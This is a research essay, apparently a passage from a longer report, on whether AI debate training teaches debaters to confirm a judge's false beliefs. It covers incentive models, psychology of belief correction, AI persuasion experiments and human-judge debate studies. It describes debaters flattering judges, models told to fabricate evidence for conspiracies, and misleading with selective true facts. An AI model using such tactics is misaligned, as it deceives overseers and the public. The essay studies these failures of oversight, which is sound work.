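A lot depends on whether the model already argues well for the truth sometimes. Suppose 5% of its truthful attempts are skilled. The average truthful attempt still wins only about 38% of the time, but skilled attempts win nearly twice as often as unskilled ones, and training can reinforce the attempts that win. If the model makes enough attempts, skilled argument can become more common even though most truthful attempts lose. If none of its attempts are skilled, training has no skilled argument to reinforce.

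UK AISI lists several early ideas for checking that a model has not missed a better strategy. One is to sample many responses from a trusted model and use the best to estimate what more exploration could achieve. If 5% of attempts are skilled, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one. Another is to hold one debater fixed and keep training its opponent. The win rate of a fixed debater who always confirms the judge's belief would fall from 50% to 30% if its opponent learned to argue skillfully for the truth. UK AISI says it does not yet know how to get robust guarantees from any of these methods.

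Exploration also helps only if a winning truthful argument exists. UK AISI notes more generally that more exploration does not necessarily produce better results when the reward function is bad. If even the best argument for the truth wins less than half the time, a debater that explores thoroughly will learn that agreeing with the judge is the best strategy.

### What a verdict teaches the debaters

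Debaters may not learn a good strategy from the judge's verdicts, even when one exists. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, abramdemski (2020) considers a judge who rules for whichever side seems more likely to be right. This seemingly sensible rule gives debaters little to learn from. A better argument doesn't help a debater win unless it changes the judge's mind. Catching the opponent in a lie may not help either, because when both sides argue badly, a lie by one is weak evidence that the other is right.

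In the post's example, a judge can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a long list. A debater should learn to split the list and state the sum of each half, as Alice does with the primes. The judge can trust the unchallenged sums only if a good opponent would have exposed a false one. Early in training, neither debater is a good opponent, so the judge has no reason to believe their sums, and a debater gains little by splitting the list. Late in training, a judge who has come to trust the first speaker may believe whatever it says and fail to penalize its errors.

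Judges with false beliefs, which the post is not about, would make the problem worse, because a debater can get better at arguing with them and still lose every time. Scoring debaters on the judge's confidence would reward that improvement, but agreeing with the judge would still score higher, so a debater free to choose its side would not keep arguing for the truth. Fixed sides would solve this, since a debater assigned to the truth in half of its debates has to practise arguing for it. In the example with skill, it would go on choosing the truth by itself once its skill passed 0.41. The developer wouldn't need to know which of the two answers was true, as long as one of them was.

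In the discussion under the post, Vanessa Kosoy defended the judge who gives an honest opinion, and suggested first training the debaters on human debates. She also preferred questions with answers assigned in advance, and abramdemski agreed that this greatly reduces the problem. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, proposed that judges assume a debater could have defended, in the time remaining, any claim the opponent left unchallenged. He did not think the issue was an important part of why debates are hard to get working in practice.

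Another suggestion was to discard debates in which both sides give the same answer, because they teach the debaters little about which answer is better. In the confirming state, this would leave only the occasional debates in which one side tells the truth. An unskilled debater arguing for the truth loses most of those, so training would still push towards the false answer.

### What the debaters know

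A debater only has to know what the judge believes to tailor its answer to that belief; it doesn't have to know that the belief is false. A debater who is unsure of the truth has an extra reason to agree with the judge. Suppose a skilled argument against the judge's belief wins 70% of the time if the belief is false and 10% of the time if it is true. The debater should contradict the judge only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the judge is wrong.

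Debaters face less pressure to agree with the judge if the judge is usually right. When the judge is right on 80% of questions, an honest debater gives the same answer on those questions as one who always agrees with the judge. Against an opponent who always agrees, an honest but unskilled debater wins 47.2% of all its debates, only 2.8 percentage points less than if it had always agreed too. Telling that difference from chance could take more than a thousand debates, but a long training run may include many more, so the difference could still show up.

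It matters more whether the debaters know what the judge believes. In the imaginary debates A and B, accuracy among 100 judges rose from 60% to 70%. If the debaters can't tell the judges apart, the true answer wins 70% of the time in either debate, so both debaters should give it. If they can, their best answer for the 40 judges who start out wrong depends on how often the truth wins among them, which is the correction rate. In debate A this rate is 50%, so the debaters have no reason to prefer either answer for those judges. In debate B it is 25%, so they should give the false answer to those 40 and the true answer to the 60 who already believe it. Accuracy would then stay at 60%, with none of the 40 corrected.

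A good average result with debaters who don't know what the judge believes does not show that the same debaters would stay honest once they could tell when a judge is mistaken.

### Judges who punish lies

Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish a misleading statement when the other side exposes it, even if that leaves the original question unanswered. Suppose the honest debater exposes a lie to the judge's satisfaction in a share c of debates and always wins those. Its chance of beating the false answer becomes

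c + (1 − c)r

With r at 36%, this exceeds one half when c is above about 22%. That threshold seems low, and exceeding it would turn the confirming equilibrium into a truthful one.

However, the judge has to recognise the lie. A judge who is sure that 91 is prime will think the debater who denies it is lying. If the judge wrongly punishes the honest debater in 10% of debates, c has to be above about 28%. Irving and colleagues also point out that a judge may keep believing an opponent's emotionally convincing point after seeing that a less convincing one was misleading.

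A debater defending something the judge already believes can also say very little to avoid getting caught. Under a stricter rule that abramdemski discusses, the first debater to say something the judge considers false loses. According to the post, this rewards debaters for refusing to explain themselves, since every further claim gives the opponent something to attack. Punishing lies probably works best when nobody can defend the false answer without making other false claims that the judge can check.

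### Yes men and newspapers

Economists have studied similar incentives in workplaces and in the press. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have a reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective evaluation. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic model. A boss has a rough estimate of some number, such as the best value for part of a design, and an employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn more about the number, the boss has to reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

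An employee who knows only that the boss's estimate is right on average does best to report honestly, because the employee's best guess at the number is also the best guess at what the boss thinks. An employee who knows that the boss's estimate is too high does better to report a number higher than their own best guess. As with the debaters, the harm comes from knowing the evaluator's opinion.

Prendergast found that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to keep workers honest. A developer who likewise stopped rewarding debaters for winning would lose the competition that makes them look for each other's mistakes. But Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) showed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that the right contract can secure both effort and honest reports. Their result concerns an employment contract, so it doesn't show that a suitable reward exists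 for two debaters in a zero-sum game, but it is a reason not to treat conformity as inevitable.

Debate adds competition to the relationship between a boss and an employee. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) examines whether competition makes newspapers more accurate. If readers want only information, even a monopoly newspaper reports the facts without slant. In the paper's main model, readers like to see their beliefs confirmed but dislike heavy slanting. The best report for them is a weighted average of the facts and their existing beliefs. For example, if the value in the data is 2, readers believe it is 10, and the weights are equal, the newspaper reports 6. When all readers share the same belief, a second newspaper lowers the price, but both newspapers still report 6.

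When readers instead disagree with each other, two competing newspapers slant in opposite directions. Their slant can be more extreme than the views of their most extreme readers, because differing from each other lets them charge more. The average reader gets more biased news than a monopoly would provide. But someone who reads both newspapers can recover the facts, since in this model newspapers slant by leaving facts out, and each prints what the other omits. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers matter more for accuracy than competition does.

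Two debaters with only one judge to please are like two newspapers whose readers all agree, in that both may slant toward what their audience already believes. If they do, hearing both sides doesn't help the judge, just as reading both papers wouldn't help a reader. Judges with differing views would not necessarily make the debaters slant in different directions, because debaters compete for a single verdict, while a newspaper can make a living from the readers on one side.

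Even a judge who cares only about the truth can give debaters an incentive to say what the judge already believes. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, point out that a consumer who is unsure how good a source is will reasonably think better of it when its reports match what the consumer expected. For example, a judge might give a claim a 5% chance of being true and think a debater is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or guessing (right 50% of the time). If the debater says the claim is true, Bayes' rule lowers the judge's probability that the debater is reliable from 50% to 22%. If the debater says it is false, the probability rises to 63%. So when the claim is true, an honest debater loses credibility, even though the judge has reasoned correctly from a mistaken starting point.

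Later feedback can reverse this. If the judge learns that the claim was true, the probability that the honest debater is reliable rises to 64%, while the probability for a debater who denied the claim falls to 17%. In this example, a debater who knows the truth and cares about its expected reputation should tell the truth if the chance that the judge will find out is above about 46%. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise find less bias when consumers receive independent evidence about what happened, and they find that competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce bias. These results are more encouraging than Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, in which readers want confirmation for its own sake and competition does nothing to correct a belief they all share.

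Feedback could change the debaters' incentives in the same way as punishing lies. If the developer learned the truth after 22% of debates, and then gave the win to whoever had been right, a debater would win more often by being honest than by lying, even with r at 36%. This works only if the debaters can't tell which questions the developer will check. Otherwise, their best strategy is to tell the truth on those questions and agree with the judge on the rest.

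This kind of feedback is hardest to get for the questions that most need debate, because nobody can easily check the answers. UK AISI's plan includes further training after the system is in use, but the reward still comes from debates, under the same reward function. If the debaters had learned to confirm a judge's false belief, that training would reward them for continuing.

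## Experiments on correcting confident errors outside AI debate

Whether debaters gain by agreeing with a mistaken judge depends largely on how often an argument for the truth would change the judge's mind. That rate can't be derived from theory, but psychologists have spent decades testing how people respond to evidence against their beliefs. The results seem to conflict. Students who read evidence for and against the death penalty became surer of their own side. In quiz experiments, the people most certain of a wrong answer were the most likely to learn the right one. More recently, short conversations with AI models have weakened some people's belief in conspiracy theories and strengthened other people's.

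### Biased assimilation

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, recruited 48 undergraduates, some in favour of capital punishment and some against it. Each student read about two purported studies, one that seemed to confirm the student's belief about whether the death penalty deters crime and one that seemed to contradict it. Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing and reported that their original beliefs had grown stronger. Lord and colleagues had predicted that people would accept confirming evidence at face value and examine contrary evidence critically. This habit, known as biased assimilation, can leave two groups further apart after they read the same evidence.

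These students were in much the same position as a debate judge, because a debate transcript also presents a case for each side. Giving two equally strong studies equal weight would have left their beliefs unchanged. Instead, their existing beliefs grew stronger, as Rabin and Schrag's model predicts for people who misread enough of the contrary evidence. But the experiment can't provide a correction rate, because the question had no agreed right answer.

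Later research supports the biased weighing of evidence more clearly than the move to extreme attitudes. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation of essays on two controversial issues. On capital punishment, participants also reported that their attitudes had become more extreme. But people may misjudge how far they have moved, which is one more reason to ask judges for a probability before and after a debate. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) separates two changes that the 1979 result had combined. Some people move from a neutral view to a moderate one, while others move from a moderate view to an extreme one. Only the second change is real polarization, and the paper reports that it happens but is infrequent.

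In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), participants spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, searched harder for ways to refute them, and as a result judged them weaker. This could matter a lot for debate, because the harm done by extra scrutiny should depend on what flaws the argument has. A hostile reader can find some weakness in almost any study of crime rates, but not in a short and valid proof.

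The size of the bias relative to the benefit of arguing well also matters to a debater. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2026) measured people's beliefs about eight claims, then had the same people rate good and bad arguments of the kind that circulate on social media. Participants' existing beliefs affected their ratings more than the quality of the arguments did. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in two experiments with 840 British adults, who rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitude to immigrants.

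Suppose a rater gives an argument two extra points for agreeing with their belief and one extra point for being good. A bad argument for the belief then scores two, and a good argument against it scores one. The rater can tell good arguments from bad ones on either side, but would still prefer the wrong debater. This fits the finding by Trippas and colleagues that belief mostly lowers the standard for accepting an argument. It also fits a follow-up experiment by Deans-Browne and colleagues, which FORRT's replication record *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role* lists as successful. Participants again preferred arguments that matched their beliefs, but they rated good arguments above inconsistent ones and ones that merely appealed to authority.

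The participants rated these arguments without an opponent pointing out the flaws in the bad ones. If a good rebuttal took two points off the bad argument in the example, the good argument would win. These experiments don't show how much a rebuttal would change the ratings of someone who dislikes the conclusion it supports.

### The backfire effect

Some psychologists made the stronger claim that correcting a false belief can strengthen it. Nyhan and Reifler reported this backfire effect in 2010. In their study, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that searchers had found such weapons. If this effect were common, an honest debater would often do best to say nothing.

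The sample was small. According to *5 Things You Should Know About the "Backfire Effect"*, a post on the blog Graph Paper Diaries, it consisted of about 130 college students, a quarter of them conservative, so a finding about conservatives depended on roughly 30 people. The post dates the research to 2005 and 2006, when the Iraq War was heavily in the news.

Wood and Porter (2018), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for factual backfire in about 10,100 people across 52 issues and did not find it. At an earlier stage of the work, they told Poynter (2016) that months of testing had produced no consistent evidence of it. People across the political spectrum generally moved at least some of the way towards the facts. They were especially willing to accept corrections that contradicted the other party, so party loyalty still affected their responses.

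On this evidence, an honest debater shouldn't generally expect a plain factual correction to make a judge's beliefs less accurate. But a correction that only partly corrects a judge's belief may not change the verdict. A judge can also accept a fact without accepting what it implies. For example, someone who learns that no one found weapons in Iraq may decide that the Iraqis hid them well.

A difference in design could reconcile these results with the death penalty experiment. Wood and Porter's participants received a correction, while the students in the 1979 experiment received a study on each side and could choose which to trust. A debate always gives the judge that choice, so the lack of backfire after corrections is only limited reassurance that debate won't backfire.

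### Confident errors and trusted feedback

The most encouraging results come from research on memory. In the usual experiment, people answer general-information questions, rate their confidence in each answer, see the correct answers, and later retake the test. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) found that participants were most likely to correct the errors they had been most confident about, an effect now called hypercorrection. They had expected these errors to be the hardest to correct, because a strong association in memory should interfere with learning a new one. When both the old answer and the right one came to mind at the retest, participants nearly always chose the right one.

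Confidence by itself doesn't make people hard to correct. A person who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably accept that it is Canberra, and the surprise may help them remember the answer. But Butler, Fazio and Marsh tested people on science questions in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* and found that confident errors can come back. This is a minor problem if the judge gives only one verdict, straight after the debate, but it would be more serious if the judge had to apply the correction to a related question a week later.

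The larger difficulty is that people in these experiments trust the feedback. Someone who gives the correct answer a 5% probability, and then hears it from a source that is right 999 times out of 1,000, should raise that probability to about 98%, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 1 to 19 by 999. A debater assigned to defend the same answer would state it whether or not it was true, so the statement alone should leave the probability at 5%, and only the debater's argument can change it.

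A developer who had a trusted source of answers would have little need for a debate. The questions in these experiments also tend to be about isolated facts. People have no reason to defend a mistake about a fact like the capital of Australia, and such a mistake hardly affects how they weigh other evidence.

### Reasoning problems with a checkable proof

Argument can also correct confident errors without a trusted source, at least when the judge can check it. Mercier illustrates this with a puzzle. Peter, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Henry, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The tempting answer is that we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married.

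The right answer is yes, whether or not Linda is married. If she is married, she is a married person looking at Henry, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Peter is a married person looking at her.

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier investigated why groups do better than individuals on problems with a demonstrably correct answer. Whoever has the right answer might persuade the others with a sound argument, or the most confident member might prevail, right or wrong. In two of the experiments, the researchers gave people working alone an argument against their own answer. Many switched to the correct one, so the argument could persuade people without a confident person to deliver it.

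Hearing the reasons, and not only the answer, also seems to matter. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier gave large discussion groups a problem of this kind. The correct, counterintuitive answer spread when members could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. In the memory experiments, the answer alone was enough because participants trusted its source in a way they wouldn't trust a fellow group member.

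Debate could work well on the marriage puzzle even against a skilled opponent. The dishonest debater would probably insist that nobody can solve the puzzle without knowing whether Linda is married. The honest debater could then ask for a single case in which the answer is no. The opponent would have to pick one, either that Linda is married or that she is not, and the judge could check it in a few seconds. Irving and colleagues hoped debate would narrow disputes in this way, and it works here because the judge has no false belief about the last step.

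The problems in these experiments were short, though, and few people have strong feelings about the answer to a problem about who is looking at whom. Many disputed questions in history, medicine or politics can't be settled by an argument that a sceptic can verify from beginning to end, so the honest side has to rely on documents, measurements and witnesses, and the judge has to decide whom to believe.

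### Conversations with AI about conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a good test of argument where no such proof exists. Many psychologists think people hold these beliefs because they satisfy needs such as certainty or control, in which case evidence should have little effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier corrections had failed because they didn't address the particular evidence each believer found convincing.

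In one study, American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their reasons, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo received the description and the rating, then spent three rounds of conversation trying to change the person's mind. The conversations averaged about eight minutes. A control group talked to the same model about an unrelated subject. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

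In the first of two experiments, belief in the chosen theory fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed it than in the control group. The relative drop was about 21%, compared with 1% for the controls. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change from the level immediately after the conversation. If everyone who did not reply had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

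These figures come from the original analysis, published in *Science*. The journal later issued an expression of concern. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan writes that the researchers told the journal that the screening rules in the manuscript didn't match those in the published analysis. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the primary analyses instead of the 2,190 first reported. They still report a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The main result therefore seems to hold, but estimates for smaller groups of participants deserve more caution.

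A 20% fall in belief does not mean that 20% of people were corrected. The nearest equivalent to a correction rate is the share who ended below the midpoint of the scale. In the first experiment, this was 27.4% of those who discussed their theory, compared with 2.4% of the controls, so nearly three-quarters of the first group still leaned towards the theory. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, thinks the needs that drew people to these theories remain. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, he compares a conspiracy theory to junk food that leaves you hungry.

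The published percentages imply that average belief fell from about 82 to about 65. If those numbers were one person's probabilities, a drop of that size would be correct under Bayes' rule for evidence about two and a half times as likely if the theory were false as if it were true. Bringing that person below 50 would take evidence more than four and a half times as likely. For a well-known hoax, the real evidence is presumably much stronger than in either case, so participants gave it some weight but probably less than it deserved.

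The conversations worked less well on beliefs that people cared about. Among participants who rated the theory as most important to their view of the world, belief fell by only 5.8 points relative to the controls (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). Among those who believed nearly all of 15 well-known conspiracy theories, it fell by about 9 points. Both groups probably include many people with entrenched false beliefs, so these declines count against the idea that evidence can't sway such people at all. But most judges whose beliefs shifted that little would still give the same verdict.

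### What makes the conversations work

The first study couldn't show whether people responded to the evidence, to the attention, or to the fact that the speaker was an AI. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, changing a key feature each time, and the effect persisted in most of them. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, attribute the effect mainly to the factual content. The speaker's identity seems to matter less. In a preregistered experiment with 955 people, reported in *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, the messages still worked when participants thought they came from a human expert.

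Conversations can also help when few facts are available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied theories about events that had just happened. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes the two experiments, which followed the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some of the 1,514 believers talked to a chatbot about the theories, some read a sheet of 15 facts with citations, and the rest talked to the chatbot about cats and dogs. The chatbot reduced belief in the theories even though investigators still knew little about the events. It could ask people to examine their own reasoning and admit that nobody yet had enough information to draw a conclusion.

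If facts account for most of the persuasion, honest debaters should have an advantage because they have more true facts to choose from. But a false statement that looks like a fact can also persuade someone who can't check it.

### Raising false beliefs

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same method works in reverse. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100, and randomly assigned each to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. An AI system independently fact-checked the theories and rated 91% false and 2% true. In all but the third experiment, the instructions explicitly allowed the AI to make up evidence.

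| Model | Average change when the AI argued for the theory | Average change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the AI that argued for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it about as much as the AI that argued against it lowered belief, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. Participants also thought the AI arguing for the conspiracy made stronger arguments and gave them more new information. This may be partly because they had picked theories they found somewhat plausible, so only the AI arguing against the conspiracy contradicted them.

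True arguments did produce large shifts in belief more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. False arguments tended to persuade many people that a theory might have some merit, while true ones more often persuaded a smaller number to abandon it. For a judge who starts out confidently wrong, a few large shifts matter more than many small ones, because only a large shift changes the verdict. But none of these participants started out confident, so the result may not apply to such a judge.

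Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy when the researchers told it to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. When they told GPT-4o to promote the conspiracy using only accurate arguments, it failed to do so in about 15% of conversations, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing for the other side. Even when it did as instructed, it was only 64% as persuasive as when it could make things up.

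Being unable to lie makes it harder, but not impossible, for a speaker to defend a falsehood. In the first three experiments, most of the claims made in favour of conspiracies were accurate, and the speakers misled people by leaving out context or placing true facts side by side to suggest a false conclusion. The dishonest debaters in Kovařík and Carey's model similarly mislead by choosing which true features to reveal. A rule against lying would catch little of this, and an opponent could do more by supplying the missing context.

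The experiments included something close to such a reply. Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then read a statement that the AI might have used false information. They also talked to a second AI, which had the whole transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had been before either conversation. In the fourth, people who had heard the case against the theory also received a correction, and it left the effect of their first conversation intact. Debate needs rebuttals to work this way, removing false beliefs and leaving true ones alone.

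This rebuttal was easier than one in a real debate for three reasons. The researchers had told participants that the first speaker had probably misled them, and this kind of trusted feedback works very well in the memory experiments. The first speaker couldn't reply. Participants had also held the stronger belief for only a few minutes, so it had little time to become entrenched.

### AI against expert human persuaders

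Part of the effect on conspiracy beliefs may come from the AI's skill at persuasion, whichever side it argues. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading AI models with human persuaders, including winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Across four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

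On questions of British policy, where neither side was simply true or false, the AI models moved people's agreement 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

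The models seem to have won mainly through volume. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than elite debaters who had received extra coaching. Those limits also cut the average number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of speakers, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, so inaccurate claims seem to have helped too.

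People showed little sign of noticing which claims were inaccurate. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims also correlated with people's feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as accurate claims did. These results count against any plan that relies on an unaided judge to spot lies.

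Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people for their views again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But in the conspiracy study, the effect hardly faded over two months. Hackenburg's follow-up came after a longer gap and asked about policy instead of fact, and either could explain the difference.

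If people change their minds mainly because they hear many claims, a short debate that follows a single line of argument would lack much of what made AI persuasive in these experiments. A longer debate would let the honest debater make more claims, but the dishonest debater could make just as many.

### Two able speakers instead of one

In all these conversations, a skilled speaker argued with someone who had far less information and no help. The AI that debunked conspiracies had read the believer's reasons in advance and could answer each one, while the believer had only a few minutes to reply. An AI consultant also argues unopposed, but a debater trying to correct the judge faces an opponent who knows as much, argues as well, and wins by defending what the judge already thinks.

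The opponent could cancel much of the effect. For example, a believer might fall from 82% to 65% after hearing only the case against the conspiracy. If a second AI also argued for the conspiracy, with a case half as strong in log-odds, the believer would end at about 74%. If the two cases were equally strong, the believer would stay at 82%. Standard GPT-4o moved people by an average of about 12 points in one direction and 13 in the other, which suggests that the two cases could realistically be equally strong, at least for people who start out unsure. For committed believers, the case for the conspiracy could be the stronger one, since participants in Edwards and Smith's study examined unwelcome arguments more harshly than welcome ones.

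Adding up two separate effects assumes that the speakers ignore each other. In a real debate they reply, which could help either side. An honest debater can expose invented evidence, which may be common. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told models to promote conspiracies, fact-checking rated as false 41% of the supporting claims by Claude Opus 4.6, 82% of those by Grok 4 and 89% of those by Gemini 3 Pro. A dishonest debater who expected a reply would probably make fewer false claims and mislead more with true ones.

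The dishonest debater can also accuse the honest one of lying. A judge who can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones can't assess that accusation either, and has more reason to credit whichever claim protects their existing belief. The honest debater needs to turn the dispute into something the judge can check, as in the marriage puzzle, or cite a source the judge already trusts.

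## Debates before human judges: missing information and false beliefs

The first debate experiments with human judges gave the honest side such a source, a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debate eventually did well in that setting. Later experiments used judges who already had views on the subject, and recorded their answers before and after the debate. Debate corrected between a third and a half of the judges who started out wrong, no more than a single AI adviser did, but it misled far fewer of those who started out right.

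### Judges who had not read the text

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reported negative results in two papers, *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. Both used QuALITY, a collection of questions about long texts. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates without full access to the information did not make judges more accurate.

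The result changed when Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a story but hid it from the judge, and debate then did better than consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used AI models as the debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 60%.

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, judges became less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive, because they agreed with the consultant more often and the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. This is some of the best evidence that competition can make persuasive skill improve judges' accuracy.

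But these judges lacked only information. They had never read the stories, so they had no opinion about them. If a debate moves such a judge from 50% to 88% confidence in the correct answer, its evidence multiplies the odds of that answer by about seven. The same evidence would move a judge who started at 5% to about 28%, so that judge would still rule for the wrong side.

The hidden text also helped because, in some of these experiments, debaters could quote from it and the judge could see that the quotation was genuine. A dispute could therefore be settled by a fact that the judge had every reason to accept, just as multiplying 7 by 13 settles whether 91 is prime. Debaters have no such fact to offer a judge who thinks the official sources are lying.

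### Judges with views about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues looked for judges who were not neutral by surveying 650 people in the United States about COVID-19. They chose 68, half with mainstream views and half sceptics. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. In the debate sessions, two copies of the AI model GPT-4o argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true, and the judge could question either copy. In the consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for a side that was right about half the time. They collected 448 sessions of each kind.

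The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. The AI systems could cite web pages from a prepared pool, with accurate pages for the true side and misinformation for the false one. Judges saw the citations but could not read the sources, so they had to decide from the arguments alone.

The sceptics' general beliefs had little bearing on whether they judged a particular claim correctly. Before the debates, sceptics judged 62.0% of claims correctly and the mainstream group 64.2%. One claim was that talking can propel droplets small enough to hang in the air for eight to 14 minutes. Another was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure. A person can be certain that a laboratory made the virus and have no strong view on either claim. Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups, but this is little evidence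 of how well it works when a false belief does drive the judge's answer.

The judges' confidence in their first answers is more informative. The table gives the rates by starting confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. The session counts are calculated from the percentages that Rahman and colleagues published.

| Starting confidence | Corrected by debate | Corrected by consultancy | Harmful reversals, debate | Harmful reversals, consultancy |
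|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% (16 of 26) | 53.6% (15 of 28) | 11.8% (4 of 34) | 40.7% (11 of 27) |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% (35 of 70) | 46.5% (33 of 71) | 20.2% (18 of 89) | 35.6% (31 of 87) |
| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% (23 of 69) | 41.9% (31 of 74) | 13.1% (21 of 160) | 26.7% (43 of 161) |

The correction rate for debate falls steadily as judges' confidence rises, and is nearly twice as high at the lowest confidence level as at the highest. In a simple test, a gap that large has about a 1% probability of arising by chance. But the test treats the sessions as independent, and each judge took part in nearly nine debates on average, so the real uncertainty is greater. The decline is still what the theory predicts for any judge who gives prior beliefs some weight, whether or not those beliefs are entrenched.

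Among judges who were strongly confident but wrong, consultancy, which uses a single adviser who is wrong half the time, corrected 41.9%, and debate corrected 33.3%. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this wide would occur 29% of the time, so this is not evidence that consultancy is better. There is also no sign here that debate is better at correcting confident errors.

"Strong" also covers a wide range of confidence. If the ratings are probabilities, a judge who is at 70 for the false answer needs evidence a little over twice as likely under the true answer as under the false one to reach even odds, while a judge at 95 needs evidence 19 times as likely. The published rates combine these judges, so the correction rate among those who were nearly certain could be well below a third.

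Debate was clearly better at keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. It caused fewer of these reversals at every level of confidence, and half as many among strongly confident judges. About 69% of strongly confident judges were right to begin with, compared with about 55% of the rest. A method that protects correct answers will therefore look good among confident judges even if it corrects few of those who are wrong.

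### How an opponent changes the result

On average, consultancy seems to correct as many mistaken judges as debate does, but this average combines two very different situations. Rahman and colleagues separated sessions where the consultant agreed with the judge's first answer from those where it disagreed.

| Judge's first answer | Argument the judge heard | Share who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
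| Wrong | Consultant for the truth | 74.7% (62 of 83) |
| Wrong | Consultant for the falsehood | 18.9% (17 of 90) |
| Wrong | Debate | 44.8% (74 of 165) |
| Right | Consultant for the falsehood | 50.7% (71 of 140) |
| Right | Consultant for the truth | 10.4% (14 of 135) |
| Right | Debate | 15.2% (43 of 283) |

An argument for the truth corrected three-quarters of the mistaken judges when it was unopposed, but 45% when an opponent argued the other side. High correction rates from one-sided conversations, such as those about conspiracy theories, are therefore a poor guide to how well the same arguments would work in a debate.

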